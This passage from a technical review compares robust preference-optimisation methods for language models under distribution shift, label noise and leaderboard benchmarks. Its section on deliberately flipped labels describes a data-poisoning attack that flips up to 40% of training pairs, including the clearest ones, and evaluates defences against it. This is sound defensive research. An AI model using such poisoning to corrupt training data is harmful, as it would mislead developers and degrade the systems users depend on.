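TPO had the highest average accuracy in every setting, but the other robust methods did not reliably beat DPO. Jian and Yang ranked seven methods, including three partial versions of TPO, by average and worst-group accuracy across the five settings, with 1 as the best rank. On Llama, DPO had an average rank of 4.15, ahead of WDPO at 5.80 and Dr. DPO at 7.00. On Qwen, WDPO averaged 3.20, DPO 5.30 and Dr. DPO 6.50. Dr. DPO's poor results are unsurprising because it is suited to flipped labels, and this experiment added none.

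Comparing TPO's advantage with and without shift helps show what caused it. If the method mainly protected against shift, its advantage should be larger when the test data change. Jian and Yang also tested two models with 3 billion parameters, so this comparison is possible for four models.

| Model | TPO's gain over DPO without a shift | Average gain under the four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.6 |
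| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 5.2 |

The Qwen results fit that explanation, but the Llama results do not. On Llama, TPO seems to have improved training in general. Tuning may have contributed, because TPO's grid of settings contains 640 combinations and ordinary DPO has none of those settings to adjust. Under shift, TPO raised worst-group accuracy by an average of only 0.45 points on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 4.7 on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

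The parts of TPO did not each work best on the shift Jian and Yang designed them for. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the prompt perturbation alone reached 85.0% when preferences changed, while the label penalty alone reached 83.3%. When group proportions changed, the three parts gave almost the same average accuracy, between 82.8% and 83.0%. These results suggest that the parts act largely as general regularisation. They also fit the earlier finding that the label penalty can weaken a preference but not reverse it.

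The changes in preference also seem to have affected few labels. Moving most of the weight from fear to anger lowered DPO's accuracy by only 1.8 points on Llama and 3.9 on Qwen. If the changed labels were spread evenly across easy and hard pairs, these drops would mean that about 2% and 5% of labels changed. Many labels may have stayed the same because the best and worst of eight completions often differ so much that the new weights still rank them in the same order. On Llama, DPO did slightly better with all three changes than with the change in preferences alone, so the differences between settings are partly noise.

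Xu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from robust training with the same emotions, but they scored the text the models generated, whereas Jian and Yang measured how the models ranked existing pairs. A method could improve generated text without ranking those pairs more accurately, so the findings do not necessarily contradict each other.

Both experiments use a reward model to define the correct preference. This makes the shift easy to control, but human preferences may not change as smoothly as the weights on two emotion scores. The language models are also small, with at most 3 billion parameters. The results therefore provide limited evidence about how a larger assistant would handle users from a new country, profession or age group.

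### Deliberately flipped labels

Jian and Yang also tested an attack in which someone flips part of the training data. They trained Llama-3.2-1B with 10% to 40% of the emotion pairs flipped and measured accuracy on clean test pairs. They flipped either random pairs or the pairs with the largest reward-model margins. They turned off TPO's group and prompt protection and used only the label penalty.

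rDPO did best against random flips, which are the kind of error it assumes. TPO generally beat DPO and performed similarly to Dr. DPO. When the attack targeted large margins, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, but TPO did best at high ones. Jian and Yang report these results only in a graph, so the exact differences are unclear.

TPO seems to benefit from penalising large positive margins, which stops the model from becoming too confident in any label. Dr. DPO relies on the model to contradict the flipped labels, which is likely a weakness. If an attacker flips enough of the clearest pairs, the model may learn the false pattern, and Dr. DPO would then discount correct labels that conflict with that pattern.

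The researchers tuned every method on clean validation pairs, which a developer whose training data have been poisoned may not have. They tried flip rates for rDPO only up to 20%, even though the attacks went up to 40%, so rDPO might have done better with a wider search.

### Conflicting leaderboard results

Xu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, as did Jian and Yang. Its six benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. One of them, IFEval, automatically checks whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit. These benchmarks do not measure a known change in preferences, but they do not need another reward model as the judge.

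The table gives scores in per cent. KLDPO uses τ = 0.01, and TPO uses a label radius of 0.005.

| Benchmark | DPO, Xu et al. | KLDPO, Xu et al. | DPO, Jian and Yang | TPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50 | 51 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| MATH (hard problems) | 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 29 | 31 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 44 | 36 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
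| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 33 | 37 | 36.8 | 37.1 |

Much of KLDPO's large apparent advantage over DPO on IFEval could come from a weak DPO baseline, because all six KLDPO scores are within 3 points of Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO. KLDPO still scored 72% with τ = 0.005.

Both teams sampled responses from the model, scored them with ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. However, Xu and colleagues used HelpSteer2 prompts, two passes over the data and β = 0.01, while Jian and Yang used UltraFeedback prompts, one pass, β = 0.1 and a learning rate ten times as high. With the lower β, the log-probabilities must move ten times as far from the reference model to produce the same margin. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, DPO's IFEval score fell from 62% after two passes to 53% after four, which suggests that training was damaging the model's ability to follow instructions. KLDPO may have limited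 this damage.

Results from the smaller models support KLDPO more strongly. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with KLDPO scored 74% on IFEval, compared with 55% for DPO in the same experiment and 61.5% for Jian and Yang's DPO. Neither comparison includes the model's score before preference training, so we can't tell whether KLDPO improved the original model or preserved more of its abilities than DPO did.

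TPO's gains were also largest on IFEval. Its best setting beat DPO by 1.8 points on the 1-billion-parameter model, 4.1 on the 3-billion and 4.2 on the 8-billion. The best label radius varied between models and benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, raising the radius from 0.005 to 0.01 reduced the IFEval score from 79.6% to 77.5%, which is almost the same as its score with no label penalty.

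When Jian and Yang compared four methods on the 1-billion-parameter model, Dr. DPO had the highest average across the six benchmarks at 29.0%, followed by TPO at 28.8%, DPO at 28.3% and WDPO at 28.0%. Dr. DPO had done worst on the emotion pairs with the same base model, so doing well on one robustness test does not reliably predict doing well on another.

### Reweighting towards a target

A developer who has examples from the target distribution can use them to direct the training. Zhu, Liu and colleagues' method, DoRA, trains a classifier to estimate whether a response comes from a preferred source. If c is the estimated probability and the two sources supply equal numbers of examples, the usual importance weight is

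w = c / (1 − c)

A response with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with c = 0.5 gets a weight of 1. Because w grows without limit as c approaches 1, DoRA adds 1/n to the denominator, where n is the number of responses per prompt. It then combines the estimates for a prompt's responses into a calibration factor h and minimises

loss = λ log E[exp(h · ℓ/λ)]

Here ℓ is the original preference loss, and λ controls how strongly training focuses on large losses. The weight on an example's gradient is proportional to h · exp(hℓ/λ). This is KLDPO's tilt with an extra factor that can reduce the influence of examples unlike the target.

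For example, take λ = 1 and two pairs with h = 1, the first with an implicit margin of −2 and the second with a margin of 1. The first pair gets about six times the weight of the second. If the first pair's h falls to 0.2, it gets less than a quarter of the second's weight, so a high loss alone is no longer enough for a pair to dominate training.

Zhu and colleagues tested DoRA with two models on HH-RLHF and used GPT-4o to compare their answers with the dataset's chosen responses. With Llama-3.1-8B, DoRA raised DPO's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4%, while rDPO reached 74.2% and Dr. DPO 73.0%. With Mistral-7B, DoRA reached 75.4%, compared with 74.8% for DPO and 77.8% for rDPO. The standard deviations were about 1 to 2 points, so DoRA had no clear overall advantage over the other robust methods.

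They also added two synthetic responses to each prompt and trained on lists of four responses. The table below shows win rates for Mistral-7B and includes RRHF and LIRE, two other methods that learn from such lists.

| Task and training method | Original | DRO alone | Calibration alone | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 75.0 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.0 |
| HH-RLHF, RRHF | 76.5 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
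| HH-RLHF, LIRE | 72.8 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Summaries, DPO | 53.3 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 55.3 |
| Summaries, RRHF | 70.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, LIRE | 82.5 | 70.0 | 78.3 | 81.0 |

DoRA beat DRO alone in all six tests, which supports the view that information about the target can prevent some of DRO's failures. But it is unclear what caused the improvement. For summaries with RRHF, DRO and calibration each lowered the win rate by at least 17 points when used alone but raised it by 2 points when combined. Such a large interaction suggests that the results are sensitive to training details.

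DoRA gave little benefit on UltraFeedback, except with LIRE, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.7% to 31.3%. With DPO, the rate fell from 18.8% to 18.3%. Zhu and colleagues note that UltraFeedback's chosen responses come from several models, which conflicts with DoRA's assumption of a single preferred source.

In these experiments, the "target" is the set of chosen responses in the training data, not a separate sample from deployment. The classifier can therefore learn the annotators' biases, and it may give less weight to pairs from people who prefer unusual answers. If those people are already under-represented, DoRA could reduce their influence further. Training the classifier to recognise prompts from real users would address a change in prompts more directly, but it could not create pairs for requests that the dataset lacks.

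### Repeated labels and new responses

Repeating some comparisons can help explain labels that the model contradicts. In the example with 1,000 annotators, a developer could ask the 200 people who chose B to compare the answers again. About 20% would choose B again if their first choices were random mistakes, and nearly all would if they had a settled preference for B. If 60% chose B again, about half of the labels for B would probably reflect a settled preference, since 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 20% = 60%.

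Repeating the question doesn't always show why people chose B. People who waver between two close answers would choose B again about 20% of the time, just like people who make random mistakes. More time or clearer instructions could help tell the two groups apart, since they should reduce mistakes more than uncertainty. Someone who consistently misunderstands the instructions would repeat the same wrong choice, so the developer should also ask people for their reasons.

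Sampling and labelling new responses from the current model addresses the shift that training causes. In the earlier example, trained model 2 gave 89% of its probability to responses outside the original pair, so a fresh sample would consist mostly of those responses. Labelling them would show whether they are good. Xu and colleagues, and Jian and Yang, sampled responses from the starting model in their leaderboard experiments, but the model moved away from those responses as training continued. A developer would need to repeat the sampling as the model changes.

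The labels on fresh responses still need checking, because a reward model trained on older answers may misjudge new ones. New responses to old prompts also do not improve coverage of what users will ask. A small labelled sample from deployment can reveal both problems, as well as a change in preferences that reweighting would miss. In an earlier example, 76% of training labels favoured a detailed answer, but only 41% of eventual users did. Labels from 400 of those users would estimate the 41% with a standard error of about 2.5 points, precise enough to show that the majority preference had reversed.
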